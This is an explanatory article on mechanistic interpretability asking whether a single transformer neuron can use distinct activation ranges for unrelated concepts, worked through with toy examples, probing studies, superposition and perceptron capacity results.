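# Can a single neuron mean different things at different activation levels?

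## What does a neuron's activation tell the rest of the network?

An artificial neural network consists of layers of small computing units called neurons. Each neuron takes in many numbers and outputs one, its activation. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to work out what the numbers inside a network represent, usually read a larger activation as a sign that more of one particular thing is present in the input. On this reading, a neuron that responds to dogs should output a small number for a blurry shape that might be a dog and a large number for a clear photograph of one.

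The definition of a neuron allows a network, in principle, to use values around 0.3 for one concept and values around 0.8 for an unrelated one. Whether a trained network could use such a scheme depends on what happens to the activation after the neuron produces it.

### The path of one number

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this stream and adds its result back in. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the stream at any depth as the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the layers have added so far. Attention layers mostly move information between tokens. Feed-forward layers, also called MLPs, work on each token separately,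 and their hidden units are what interpretability researchers usually mean by "neurons".

A neuron first multiplies each input by a weight and adds the products to get a weighted sum. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives a toy example with inputs of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and a neuron with weights of 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. The neuron's sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606, or about 0.67. Another neuron in the same layer has large negative weights, and its sum is about −3.02.

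The second step passes this sum, z, through a nonlinear function. Early transformers used the rectified linear unit:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

With ReLU the first toy neuron outputs 0.67 and the other outputs 0. A smoother alternative is the Gaussian error linear unit:

GELU(z) = z · Φ(z)

Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below z. GELU leaves large positive sums almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into values close to zero. With GELU, the two toy neurons would output about 0.50 and −0.004. A GELU neuron's output can be slightly negative, but never below about −0.17.

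Most recent models use a gated unit, which computes two weighted sums of the same inputs and multiplies them after putting one through a nonlinear function. In the version known as SwiGLU, with g for the gate sum and p for the plain one, the activation is:

a = SiLU(g) · p, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g))

SiLU has much the same shape as GELU, so a strongly negative g shuts the gate and a positive g opens it. The plain sum p can be any positive or negative number, so the neuron's activation can be strongly negative. If g is 2 and p is −1.5, the activation is about −2.64. If g is −3, the gate is nearly shut and the same p gives an activation of only about +0.21.

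*GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) compared these functions in models matched for size and computation. After the full training run, the prediction error on held-out text, measured as log-perplexity, was 1.677 with ReLU, 1.679 with GELU and 1.636 with SwiGLU. Shazeer had no explanation for the gain and credited "divine benevolence". SwiGLU is still the most widely adopted gated unit, according to *Prox* (2026), and is used in models including Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral.

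Each neuron has an output vector, a list of numbers as long as the residual stream. Training sets this vector, which then stays the same for every input. The neuron multiplies its output vector by its activation, and the layer adds the product to the stream. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) describes a gated neuron as having three weight vectors, two on the input side (for the plain sum and the gate) and one on the output side. However complicated the input side is, it produces one number, which only scales the output vector. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, accordingly treat a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector", meaning that the context determines how strongly the neuron pushes in a direction set by the output vector alone.

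Suppose the stream had only three coordinates and a neuron's output vector w were (2, −1, 0.5). An activation of 0.3 adds (0.6, −0.3, 0.15). An activation of 0.8 adds (1.6, −0.8, 0.4), which is longer but points in the same direction. No input can make the neuron add (1, 1, 1). The direction changes only when the activation turns negative, which reverses it.

Trained models use that reversal. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token "John" both in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in an unrelated prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's gate opens only when its activation is negative, so it contributes −w.

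Later neurons then take weighted sums of the stream, and the fixed direction carries through to them. Let a later neuron have input weights (1, 1, 2). Its weighted sum picks up 2 − 1 + 1 = 2 for each unit of the first neuron's activation, so an activation of 0.3 contributes 0.6 and an activation of 0.8 contributes 1.6. Other weights would change the factor of 2, perhaps to zero or to a negative number, but the contribution would still be that factor times the activation. Attention layers also begin by taking weighted sums, so the same holds for them. (Transformers rescale the stream before each layer reads it. For any given input, this multiplies all the contributions by a common factor and leaves their proportions alone.)

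### Amounts, cut-offs and ranges

The rest of the network can use a neuron's activation in more than one way. In a graded code, a larger activation means more of a concept, or more certainty that it is present. If a neuron responds to French text, 0.3 might go with an English sentence that contains a French phrase, and 0.8 with a sentence wholly in French. In a threshold code, the concept counts as present once the activation passes a cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.5, an activation of 0.3 counts as no French, while 0.8 and 1.4 both count as French.

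A later ReLU neuron can easily apply a cut-off because it can add a constant, its bias, to its weighted sum. With a weight of 2 and a bias of −1, it outputs ReLU(2a − 1) for an activation a. This is 0 for every activation up to 0.5, then 0.6 at an activation of 0.8 and 1.8 at 1.4. The readout, meaning the later computation that uses the activation, mixes the two codes here because its output stays at 0 up to the cut-off and then rises with the activation.

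In both codes, a higher activation never makes the network treat the text as less French. A different neuron might have an activation near 0 on most text, about 0.3 on recipes and about 0.8 on tax law. A later layer that uses this neuron to detect recipes has to respond at 0.3 and stop responding at 0.8. This is a range code, in which later computation treats a middle range of activations differently from the values on both sides of it.

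| Activation | Graded code for French | Threshold code for French, cut-off 0.5 | Range code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no French | no French | neither topic |
| 0.3 | a little French, or possibly French | no French | recipe |
| 0.8 | much French, or surely French | French | tax law |

The recipe neuron has a single fixed output vector, w, so recipes add 0.3w to the stream and tax law adds 0.8w. Any weighted sum that is nonzero for the recipe signal has the same sign and is more than twice as large for the tax-law signal. Because the two signals point in the same direction, the network can only distinguish the topics by the length of the vector.

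### Features and directions

Most of interpretability's vocabulary for what an activation represents developed around the assumption that direction carries meaning. The basic term is *feature*, which roughly means whatever inside the network corresponds to one concept, such as the colour red or words of praise. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activation predict the presence of the concept, and that changing the activation change the network's behaviour where that concept is concerned. A feature may coincide with a single neuron or be a pattern across many. Neurons are natural places to look because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, which sets their axes apart from other directions in the layer. The coordinates of the residual stream are not set apart in this way. The term "feature" is still loosely defined, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave three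 working definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* because they were not confident of any single one.

A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts. The best-known example is a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, which Anthropic (2023) cited when arguing that neurons are the wrong unit for human understanding. Another, in a small language model, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A neuron with a range code also serves several concepts, but Barez and colleagues' definition of a polysemantic neuron requires its activation to be large for both concepts. An output of 0.8 from such a neuron could mean a cat or a car, and the rest of the network can only distinguish them using the activity of other neurons, whereas with a range code the value alone would be enough.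 There is again dispute about how common polysemantic neurons are, because *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) and *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) find most neurons far more readable than the older work suggested.

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap a little. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in very small networks that had to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recover it. With five features and two dimensions, a network whose features were usually all active kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was active only rarely, the networks stored extra ones. This caused interference, in which one active feature looks like faint traces of others,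 but rare features are seldom active together and a ReLU can filter out small traces. At first the extra features came in opposed pairs, with each feature's vector exactly the negative of its partner's. The two features in a pair lie on opposite sides of zero along the same line, so a later neuron can respond to them differently based on sign alone.

Superposition is a hypothesis about why neurons look polysemantic, and observing such neurons doesn't establish that it is the cause. Barez and colleagues point to work showing that polysemantic neurons can appear even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, where the need for it is greater, but not among feed-forward neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference.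 The hypothesis has nonetheless shaped the field's main tool, the sparse autoencoder. Researchers train this second network to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a fixed direction, and the autoencoder gives it a strength for each input.

That format takes for granted the linear representation hypothesis, the view that networks represent concepts as directions, with the length along a direction giving the strength of the concept. As *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) puts it, a layer represents a set of features as a weighted sum of vectors. If φ₁, φ₂ and so on are the directions and α₁, α₂ and so on their strengths for some input, the layer's state h is approximately:

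h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah defined "linear" by two requirements. Features must combine by addition, and scaling a feature's vector up or down must make the feature more or less intense. Every point a feature can occupy therefore lies on a ray that starts at zero (or at some fixed offset). All points on that ray have the same meaning, and a different meaning requires a different direction.

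A range code violates the scaling requirement. The recipe signal 0.3w and the tax-law signal 0.8w lie on the same ray, so under the hypothesis they must be a weaker and a stronger case of one concept, not two concepts. Elhage and colleagues remark that one can see nonlinear schemes as linear ones with more exotic features, so one could keep the hypothesis by defining a single feature, "the quantity that is 0.3 for recipes and 0.8 for tax law". But this is a poor fix, because nobody who found that feature could say what more of it would mean.

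How much the linear representation hypothesis counts against range codes depends on which form of it one holds. The strong form says that all concepts are best represented by linear features, so a range code would be a counterexample. The weaker form says this only of some concepts, which leaves room for range codes. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weaker form. Simple linear classifiers can read many concepts off a model's activations, and adding a single vector to the activations can steer what the model does. They also list enough counterexamples to call the hypothesis a useful approximation rather than a universal law. Elhage and colleagues accepted from the start that a network with several layers could build a nonlinear representation and recover the information from it. They doubted that networks do this much because their intuition was that such representations are generally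 inefficient.

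## What would count as a code by activation range, and what only resembles one?

Whether trained networks contain range codes is an empirical question, and answering it requires a test that the recipe neuron would pass and an ordinary neuron would fail. The test combines two conditions, one on what the neuron's activation is associated with in the data and one on how the rest of the network uses that activation.

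### The two conditions

The encoding condition is about probabilities. Suppose a researcher records a neuron's activation a on many texts and works out P(concept | a), the share of texts containing the concept among those with an activation close to a. In a range code this probability rises and then falls as a grows. There are three activations a₁ < a₂ < a₃ such that:

P(concept | a₂) > P(concept | a₁) and P(concept | a₂) > P(concept | a₃)

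For recipes, the three values could be 0, 0.3 and 0.8. In a graded or threshold code the probability may level off, but it doesn't come down again.

The use condition concerns what happens when a researcher overwrites the activation with a chosen value while the model processes a text, then lets the later layers run from there. In a range code, moving the activation into the range produces the concept's downstream effects, and moving it past the range removes them. For example, setting the recipe neuron to 0.3 on a neutral text should make the model assign more probability to words like "teaspoon" and to oven temperatures. That increase should disappear at 0.8, a value the neuron reaches on tax law without intervention. The definition doesn't depend on how the later layers produce this pattern.

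In a code by activation range, the neuron's effect on a topic such as recipes has to fall again as its activation keeps rising. If the model gets worse at recipes when someone sets the neuron to zero, the neuron matters for recipes, but a graded or threshold neuron would give the same result.

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* takes similar conditions from the philosophy of cognitive science. In this account, part of a network represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the part can misrepresent the property. Harding offers these conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition. The use condition also applies to misrepresentation. If a tax-law text gave the recipe neuron an activation of 0.3, the later layers should process the text as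 a recipe.

Encoding also depends on which texts the researcher collects. In a collection of cookbooks and novels, with no tax law, the probability of a recipe would rise with the activation and stay high, so the recipe neuron would appear to have a threshold code.

### Why encoding alone proves little

A neuron can meet the encoding condition and still do nothing. If the recipe neuron's output vector were all zeros, its activation would still be 0.3 on recipes and 0.8 on tax law, and the plot of P(recipe | a) would not change, but no later computation could depend on it. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) proves more generally that a readout can recover a property from a representation even when no intervention on that property changes the classifier's prediction.

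Trained networks also carry information they don't need. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help with the task. They then trained a probe, a small separate classifier, to recover tense from the models' sentence vectors. The probe was right 78–83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and it did about as well on these models as on models trained with mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with, since accuracy was only 60–63% for models that started with random ones.

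Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, could directly check which information their models used because they knew what the task required. Their two-layer transformers learned to close nested brackets, as in ([{}]). On the harder versions of the task, a probe's estimate of the nesting depth had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth, but deleting the directions that the probe relied on did not reduce accuracy. When they instead blocked each closing bracket's attention to its opening partner, accuracy on distant pairs fell by 0.967 (on a scale from 0 to 1), compared with 0.014 when they blocked a random connection. Further interventions showed that the depth directions help to steer attention, but the probe's success did not show how little the answers depended on them.

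The gap appears in larger models too. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that relations between a category and its members were linearly readable in four language models, but in Qwen3 14B the directions often had only weak control over the predicted word. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in vision transformers that count objects. A probe could read the count from some final-layer tokens that no longer affected the answer, but it got little from some middle-layer tokens that did affect it. Neuroscientists have the same problem. The *MINT* toolbox includes a measure called intersection information, which covers only the sensory information in neural activity that also informs the animal's choice.

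Range codes require even more caution, because P(concept | a) can rise and then fall as activation increases even in a neuron that the network uses heavily but in some ordinary graded way. Most of the look-alikes below are of this kind.

### One concept on each pole

A neuron's activation can have two meanings if one concept makes it positive and another makes it negative. The simplest example is a toy model that Elhage and colleagues used to study superposition. Two features, x₁ and x₂, are each zero most of the time and otherwise lie between 0 and 1. The model has to squeeze them into one number, t, and then recover both. With weights of +1 and −1, it computes:

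t = x₁ − x₂, with ReLU(t) as the estimate of x₁ and ReLU(−t) as the estimate of x₂

| x₁ | x₂ | t | Estimate of x₁ | Estimate of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The recovery is perfect unless both features are active at once. In that case each estimate is too low by the smaller of the two values.

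How well this works depends on how often the two features are active together. Suppose each is active with probability p, independently of the other, and its value when active is uniform between 0 and 1. Both are active with probability p², and the square of the smaller value then averages 1/6, so the expected squared error over the two estimates is p²/3. The alternative is to store x₁ alone and always guess the average, p/2, for x₂, which gives an error of p/3 − p²/4. For p = 0.2, the shared number has an error of about 0.013 and the alternative about 0.057. Sharing is better whenever p is below 4/7, but much worse when both features are always active (0.33 against 0.08).

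Gradient descent finds the shared solution under roughly these conditions. *Even Smaller Models of Superposition*, a step-by-step reconstruction of the toy model, set each feature to zero 80% of the time, so that at least one was zero in 96% of inputs. Training arrived at weights of opposite sign, such as +1 and −1, when the output had a ReLU, but not when the ReLU was removed or the features were almost never zero. Elhage and colleagues also varied the importance of the second feature from a tenth to ten times that of the first, and found that the best solution switches abruptly between sharing the number and dropping a feature.

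This neuron has two ordinary codes, one for each sign and each starting at zero, rather than a range code. For every positive t, x₁ is certainly active, and its estimate keeps growing with t, with no upper limit past which something else replaces x₁. The same holds for x₂ in the negative direction. Cammarata accordingly counts a neuron's poles (its positive and negative sides) separately when estimating how many serve a single function.

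Values of t near 0 usually mean that neither feature is present. That would make it a range code only if some later computation had an effect when t was near 0 that it had at neither end, such as promoting a word like "neither". In the toy model, both feature estimates are switched off when t is near 0.

### Weak activations for looser relatives

Cammarata describes a language-model neuron that responds strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to MAGA hats and people associated with Trump. Another neuron Cammarata describes responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages, steam engines and the technology of the period.

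These neurons can meet the encoding condition even though a graded code describes them just as well. Stories of other voyages may be rare among texts with near-zero activation, common among those with weak activation, and rare again at the highest activations, where nearly every text is about the Titanic itself. The whole scale can still be described as closeness to the Titanic.

The use condition separates the two descriptions. The neuron's output vector is fixed, so by default a strong activation pushes in the same direction as a weak one, only harder. For a range code, some later computation would have to treat the text as a sea voyage when the push is weak and stop doing so when it is strong. It is hard to see why training would produce that, because a text about the Titanic is still about a sea voyage. Recipes and tax law are different because the higher activation rules out the concept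 linked to the lower one. The Titanic case therefore counts as a graded code, unless an intervention shows an effect that disappears at the highest activations.

Weak activations sometimes go with concepts that have no evident relation to the neuron's main one, and these cases are better candidates for a code by activation range. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) examined 128 randomly chosen units in image-recognition networks across their full range of activations. About 85% responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in that range, compared with 31% in an earlier study that looked only at the highest activations. This is evidence only about what the units encode, because an unrelated concept has no effect if later cut-offs filter out the small activations.

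### A middle interval of the input

Some neurons respond to a middle range of a quantity in the input. For example, a neuron's activation might be 0 for a temperature of 5 °C, 0.2 for 16 °C, 0.9 for 21 °C, 0.2 for 26 °C and 0 again for 35 °C. The next layer could then treat any activation above 0.5 as room temperature.

This neuron has a threshold code, although a plot of its activation against temperature has a hump in the middle and so resembles a range code. The hump appears because earlier layers have already turned the room-temperature interval into a large activation. The neuron fails the encoding condition because the probability of room temperature only rises as the activation increases, from near zero at 0 to near certainty at 0.9. It also fails the use condition because the next layer applies a single cut-off.

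Suppose the temperature had reached the humped neuron as the activation of one earlier neuron, with 0.21 for 21 °C and 0.35 for 35 °C. That earlier neuron would have a range code, because the network would treat its middle activations as room temperature and those on either side as something else. The humped neuron would be its readout. A later neuron that detected recipes from the recipe neuron would have the same humped response. A humped response is therefore a reason to look one step further back, for a single neuron that supplies the quantity and so may have a range code. If the network instead assembles the quantity from the activations of many neurons, none of them has to have one.

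### Neurons that are periodic in their input

In modular addition, numbers wrap around as on a clock, so with a modulus of 23, 20 + 8 gives 5. Networks trained on this task contain neurons whose activations rise and fall repeatedly as the input grows. Several separate sets of inputs therefore produce the same activation, which can look like an elaborate code by activation range.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, give the cleanest account of what such neurons do. They trained a two-layer network with 512 ReLU neurons to add modulo 23. Each neuron ended up with one frequency k, which sets ω = 2πk/23, and a phase φ of its own. Its input weight for the number j is α cos(ωj + φ), and its output weight for the answer j is β cos(ωj + 2φ). For the inputs x and y, the activation is:

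a = ReLU(α cos(ωx + φ) + α cos(ωy + φ))

The neuron then adds a · β cos(ωj + 2φ) to the score of every possible answer j.

Suppose a neuron has k = 1, φ = 0 and α = β = 1. For 0 + 0 its activation is 2, the highest possible, which adds 2 to the score of answer 0 and subtracts 1.15 from the score of answer 8. For 3 + 5 its activation is 0.89. This middle value is more typical of sums such as 8 than an activation of 0 or 2 is, so the encoding condition holds. If the neuron used a range code, it would now raise the score of answer 8. Instead, it adds 0.89 to the score of answer 0 and subtracts 0.51 from the score of answer 8. This is the same pattern as before at less than half the strength, and it favors the wrong answer. The network still gets 3 + 5 right because other neurons outweigh this one. For example, a neuron with the phase −4ω has an activation of 1.93 on 3 + 5 and adds all of it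 to the score of answer 8. He and colleagues describe the combined effect as a majority vote in which the errors of individual neurons cancel.

The same holds in transformers. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) analyzed a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113. Fixed weighted sums of its neurons' activations closely match sines and cosines of the sum of the inputs, with more than 90% of the variance explained, and the output weights use these weighted sums directly. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) identified 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that respond periodically to the sum of two numbers. Setting them all to zero cut the model's addition accuracy from 95% to 24%, so the model does use them. But each neuron contributes its activation times a fixed output vector, and the total of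 these contributions indicates the answer. One of the neurons responds to odd sums and another to even sums. Their output vectors point in almost the same direction, and their contributions oppose each other only because the even neuron's activation is always negative.

A periodic neuron is therefore complicated only on its input side, and periodicity alone does not give it a range code.

### Classes that happen to line up

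Suppose a researcher sorts texts into several classes, records one neuron's activation on each text, and plots the distribution of activations for each class. The result is a row of bell curves with little overlap. Each class seems to have its own activation range, and the ranges of the middle classes have both a lower and an upper limit.

A network with a purely linear code produces the same pattern. Suppose four topics form clusters in a space whose axes are the activations of two neurons. Within each cluster, each activation varies around the centre with a standard deviation of 0.3.

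| Topic | Average activation of neuron 1 | Average activation of neuron 2 | Weather score (−a₁ + 2a₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Weather | −1 | 2 | 5 |
| Football | 1 | −2 | −5 |
| Poetry | 2 | 1 | 0 |

On neuron 1 alone, about 95% of the weather texts have activations between −1.5 and 0, as do about 5% of the chess texts and almost no others. If the topics are equally common, the probability that a text is about weather is above 99% at an activation of −1 and below 1% at −2 or 1, so neuron 1 clearly meets the encoding condition.

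But the network doesn't need to use that range. It can compute the weather score in the last column, a weighted sum of the two activations, and apply a cut-off of 2.5. Only about one weather text in 10,000 falls below this cut-off, and texts on other topics exceed it about as rarely.

Intervening on neuron 1 can show whether the network uses a range code. A typical weather text has activations of −1 and 2 and a weather score of 5. If the network used a range code, moving neuron 1 down to −2, in the chess range, should remove the weather effects, but the score rises to 6. Moving it up to 1, in the middle of the football range, gives a score of 3, which still counts as weather. A typical chess text has a score of 0. Moving its neuron 1 to −1, the centre of the weather range, should produce the weather effects under a range code, but the score drops to −1. In all three cases, raising neuron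 1 lowers the weather score and lowering it raises the score, regardless of the range.

Nothing here depends on the particular numbers. A neuron's axis is one direction v in the space of activations, and its activation on a text is the projection of the text's point x onto it, v · x. If a cluster has a normal distribution with centre μ and covariance Σ (the matrix that describes its spread), its projection is a bell curve:

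v · x ~ N(v · μ, vᵀΣv)

An activation that sums many small contributions tends towards a bell-shaped distribution, so each class gives a roughly normal curve with its own mean. If the K classes all have different means, K − 2 of those means lie between the lowest and the highest. Four classes therefore give two intermediate means and fourteen give twelve, for any neuron and however the network uses its activation.

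In a space with d dimensions, two centres a distance D apart typically differ by only about D/√d along any one axis, so the curves will overlap heavily for most neurons. But a researcher who searches thousands of neurons for those that best separate the classes will find some whose ranges overlap little.

Projection also changes the order of the classes from one neuron to the next. Weather is in the middle on neuron 1 and at the top on neuron 2. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar switch between two coordinates of a Llama model's hidden state, which it calls "neurons". On one, science news is in the middle and business news is above it, and on the other they swap positions.

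So we should expect separate ranges on one neuron with or without a range code, and finding them is hardly evidence for either. This would be different if the centres of all the classes lay on a single line in the full space, not just in one projection of it. Then no cut-off in any direction could separate a middle class from the classes on both sides, and a network would need to respond to a range to detect it. In general, if the clusters are tight enough, a single cut-off can pick out a class when its centre lies outside the smallest convex shape that contains the other centres. A middle class on a line never meets this condition, but a handful of centres in a space with thousands of dimensions nearly always will.

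## How much more could a neuron store by using ranges?

If later layers can respond to a middle range of activations, one activation value can replace two or more. How many values this saves depends on the task. Every known scheme also requires something extra, such as a more complicated readout, finer precision or more layers.

### Exclusive-or

The smallest example is exclusive-or, a question about two inputs that are each 0 or 1. The answer is yes when exactly one of them is 1. Suppose a neuron simply adds the inputs, so that its activation is s = x₁ + x₂:

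| x₁ | x₂ | s | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | no |

The answer is yes only at the middle value, so a readout that responds to s between 0.5 and 1.5 gets all four cases right.

A single cut-off can't do this, whatever the weights. Suppose the answer is yes when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ exceeds θ. The first row requires θ to be at least 0, and the two middle rows require w₁ and w₂ each to exceed θ. But then w₁ + w₂ exceeds 2θ, which is at least θ, so the last row comes out as yes too. In *Techniques of replica symmetry breaking and the storage problem of the McCulloch-Pitts neuron*, Györgyi recounts how Minsky and Papert's proof that a single-cut-off unit fails at some elementary logical tasks caused a crisis in neural network research, which ended when researchers learned to train networks with several layers.

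One cut-off on a weighted sum is enough to answer 14 of the 16 possible yes/no questions about two binary inputs. The other two are whether the inputs differ (exclusive-or) and whether they are equal. Checking whether a weighted sum falls in a middle range is enough to answer these too. To test for equality, the neuron can compute x₁ − x₂, which is 0 when the inputs are equal and 1 or −1 when they differ.

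This saving requires a more complex readout. With n inputs, the corresponding question is whether the number of 1s is odd. The sum still fits in one activation, but the answer flips at every step from 0 to n, so the readout needs n cut-offs. The sum also loses information, because you can't tell from s = 1 which input was 1.

### Two numbers in one

A range code can also keep two quantities apart in one activation. In an appendix, Elhage and colleagues give a simple scheme for packing two numbers x and y, each at least 0 and below 1, into a single number t:

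t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y) / Z

Z is a whole number chosen in advance, and ⌊Zx⌋ is Zx rounded down. With Z = 3, x determines which third of the scale t falls in, and y determines its position within that third. For x = 0.5 and y = 0.2, Zx is 1.5, which rounds down to 1, so t = (1 + 0.2)/3 = 0.4.

We decode t by multiplying it by 3, which gives 1.2. The whole-number part, 1, means that x was in the middle third, so the best guess for x is the midpoint, 0.5. The remainder, 0.2, is y. We recover x exactly here only because it happened to be a midpoint. An x of 0.6 would also have given t = 0.4 and been decoded as 0.5.

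Only y has a range code. As t grows, the estimate of x rises in steps from 1/6 to 1/2 to 5/6, so x has a coarse graded code. The estimate of y rises from 0 to nearly 1 in each third of t's range and then drops back. A later neuron that detects whether y is above 0.5 must respond when t is between 1/6 and 1/3, between 1/2 and 2/3, or between 5/6 and 1, and stay silent otherwise.

To compare this with linear compression, suppose that x and y are independent and uniformly distributed. The scheme recovers y exactly. Its error on x, called e here, is uniform between −1/6 and 1/6, so the summed squared error is:

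E[e²] = 3 · ∫ e² de (from −1/6 to 1/6) = 3 · (2/3) · (1/6)³ = 1/108 ≈ 0.009

A network could instead keep x and always guess 1/2 for y. The expected squared error is the variance of y, which is 1/12, or about 0.083. It could also store the average, (x + y)/2, and use it to estimate both. Each estimate is off by |x − y|/2, so the squared errors add up to (x − y)²/2. The variance of x − y is 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6, so the expected squared error is again 1/12. No linear scheme does better, because the total variance of x and y is 1/6 and one weighted sum can account for at most half of it.

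The packed code therefore has a ninth of the error, and in general its error is smaller by a factor of Z². It also works when both features are always active, as they are here. Sharing a number by sign fails in that case, and the toy model that stored one feature on each pole had an error of 0.33.

The formula has jumps, and a network built from continuous functions can't produce them. Elhage and colleagues replaced each jump with a steep straight line of width ε. Even with ε as large as 0.1 and Z as small as 3, the scheme had a lower error than linear compression.

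A rough calculation shows why there is room for such slopes. With Z = 3, the encoder has jumps at x = 1/3 and x = 2/3, so slopes 0.1 wide affect a fifth of all values of x. For those values the decoded y is effectively a random number, with an expected squared error of 1/6. This adds about 0.033 to the total, which comes to about 0.043 if the decoding itself stays exact. That is still only half of 1/12. (One reason for the doubts Elhage and colleagues have about such codes is that decoding takes many neurons.)

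The resource that pays for this gain is precision, since t has to carry the digits of both numbers. With Z = 1,000, an x of 0.417 and a y of 0.862 become t = 0.417862. If t can take only M distinct values, giving Z levels to x leaves M/Z levels for y, and the summed error is about:

1/(12Z²) + Z²/(12M²)

The error is smallest when Z = √M, where it equals 1/(6M). With 8 bits, t has 256 values, each variable gets 16 levels, and the error is about 0.00065. A larger Z would make x more precise and y less precise.

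In some cases, using ranges saves at most one neuron, because a network with two neurons doesn't need them. Suppose a text can be about only one of eight topics. A single neuron could give each topic its own activation range, and the six topics in the middle would need a range readout. With two neurons, the network can place the eight topics evenly around a circle of radius 1. Measured along a topic's own direction, that topic is at 1 and its nearest neighbours are at about 0.71, so a cut-off of 0.85 separates it from the rest.

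### Patterns per weight

Well before current interpretability research, mathematicians and physicists studied how many examples one unit can store in its weights. The unit receives N inputs, computes a weighted sum and answers yes or no. Each example has random inputs and a label decided by a coin toss. The capacity is the largest number of examples per weight for which some choice of weights gets every label right. Capacity measures what the weights can store, not what an activation conveys, but it shows how much more a unit can store when its answer can depend on ranges of the weighted sum.

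With one cut-off, the capacity is 2, a result of Winder and Cover that Györgyi reviews. It comes from counting the labelings a unit can produce. If the cut-off is at zero and the p examples are in general position (no N of them lie in one plane or hyperplane through zero), that number is:

C(p, N) = 2 · [(p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1)]

There are 2^p possible labelings of p examples. When p = 2N, by the formula, exactly half of them are achievable, such as 8 of 16 for four examples and two weights. When N is large, the achievable fraction drops sharply around this point. With 100 weights, a random labeling of 150 examples is achievable more than 99.99% of the time, and one of 250 examples less than 0.1% of the time.

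Olafsson and Abu-Mostafa (1988) estimated upper and lower bounds on the capacity of units with several cut-offs in *The capacity of multilevel threshold functions*, correcting an earlier published estimate. They found that adding cut-offs increases capacity more than adding inputs does, and that the exact number of achievable labelings depends strongly on how the examples are arranged.

With enough cut-offs, a unit could store any set of labels. Almost any choice of weights gives each of p examples a different sum, so putting a cut-off between every two neighbouring sums with different labels classifies every example correctly. But random labels require about p/2 cut-offs, which then act as a lookup table, and the weights store nothing. The interesting question is how much a few cut-offs can add.

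A counting argument gives a ceiling. Fix m cut-offs and consider the space of all possible weights. Each example divides this space with m parallel hyperplanes, one for each cut-off, and all weights within the same cell give the same answers. With p examples, the number of cells is at most the sum of (p choose k) · mᵏ for k from 0 to N. The unit can't produce all 2^p labelings with fewer than 2^p cells. For large N, the ceiling on the capacity α is therefore the solution of:

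H(1/α) + log₂(m)/α = 1, where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

| Cut-offs (m) | Ceiling on examples per weight |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 7.6 |
| 1,000 | 15.3 |

The second cut-off, which makes a middle range possible, raises the limit on what a neuron could store the most. The gains from further cut-offs shrink quickly. Each cut-off also makes the readout more complicated, and the weighted sums have to be precise enough to fall on the right side of every cut-off.

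The best-studied case is the reversed-wedge perceptron, which has three cut-offs. It answers like an ordinary unit when the weighted sum u is far from zero and gives the opposite answer when u is within a distance γ of zero:

answer = sign(u + γ) · sign(u) · sign(u − γ)

The unit thus outputs yes when its input is above γ or between −γ and 0. Inoue, Nishimori and Kabashima note in *Generalization ability of a perceptron with non-monotonic transfer function* that this unit is identical to a parity machine, a small multilayer network that multiplies the signs of its hidden units. The unit's more complicated response function therefore replaces the hidden units.

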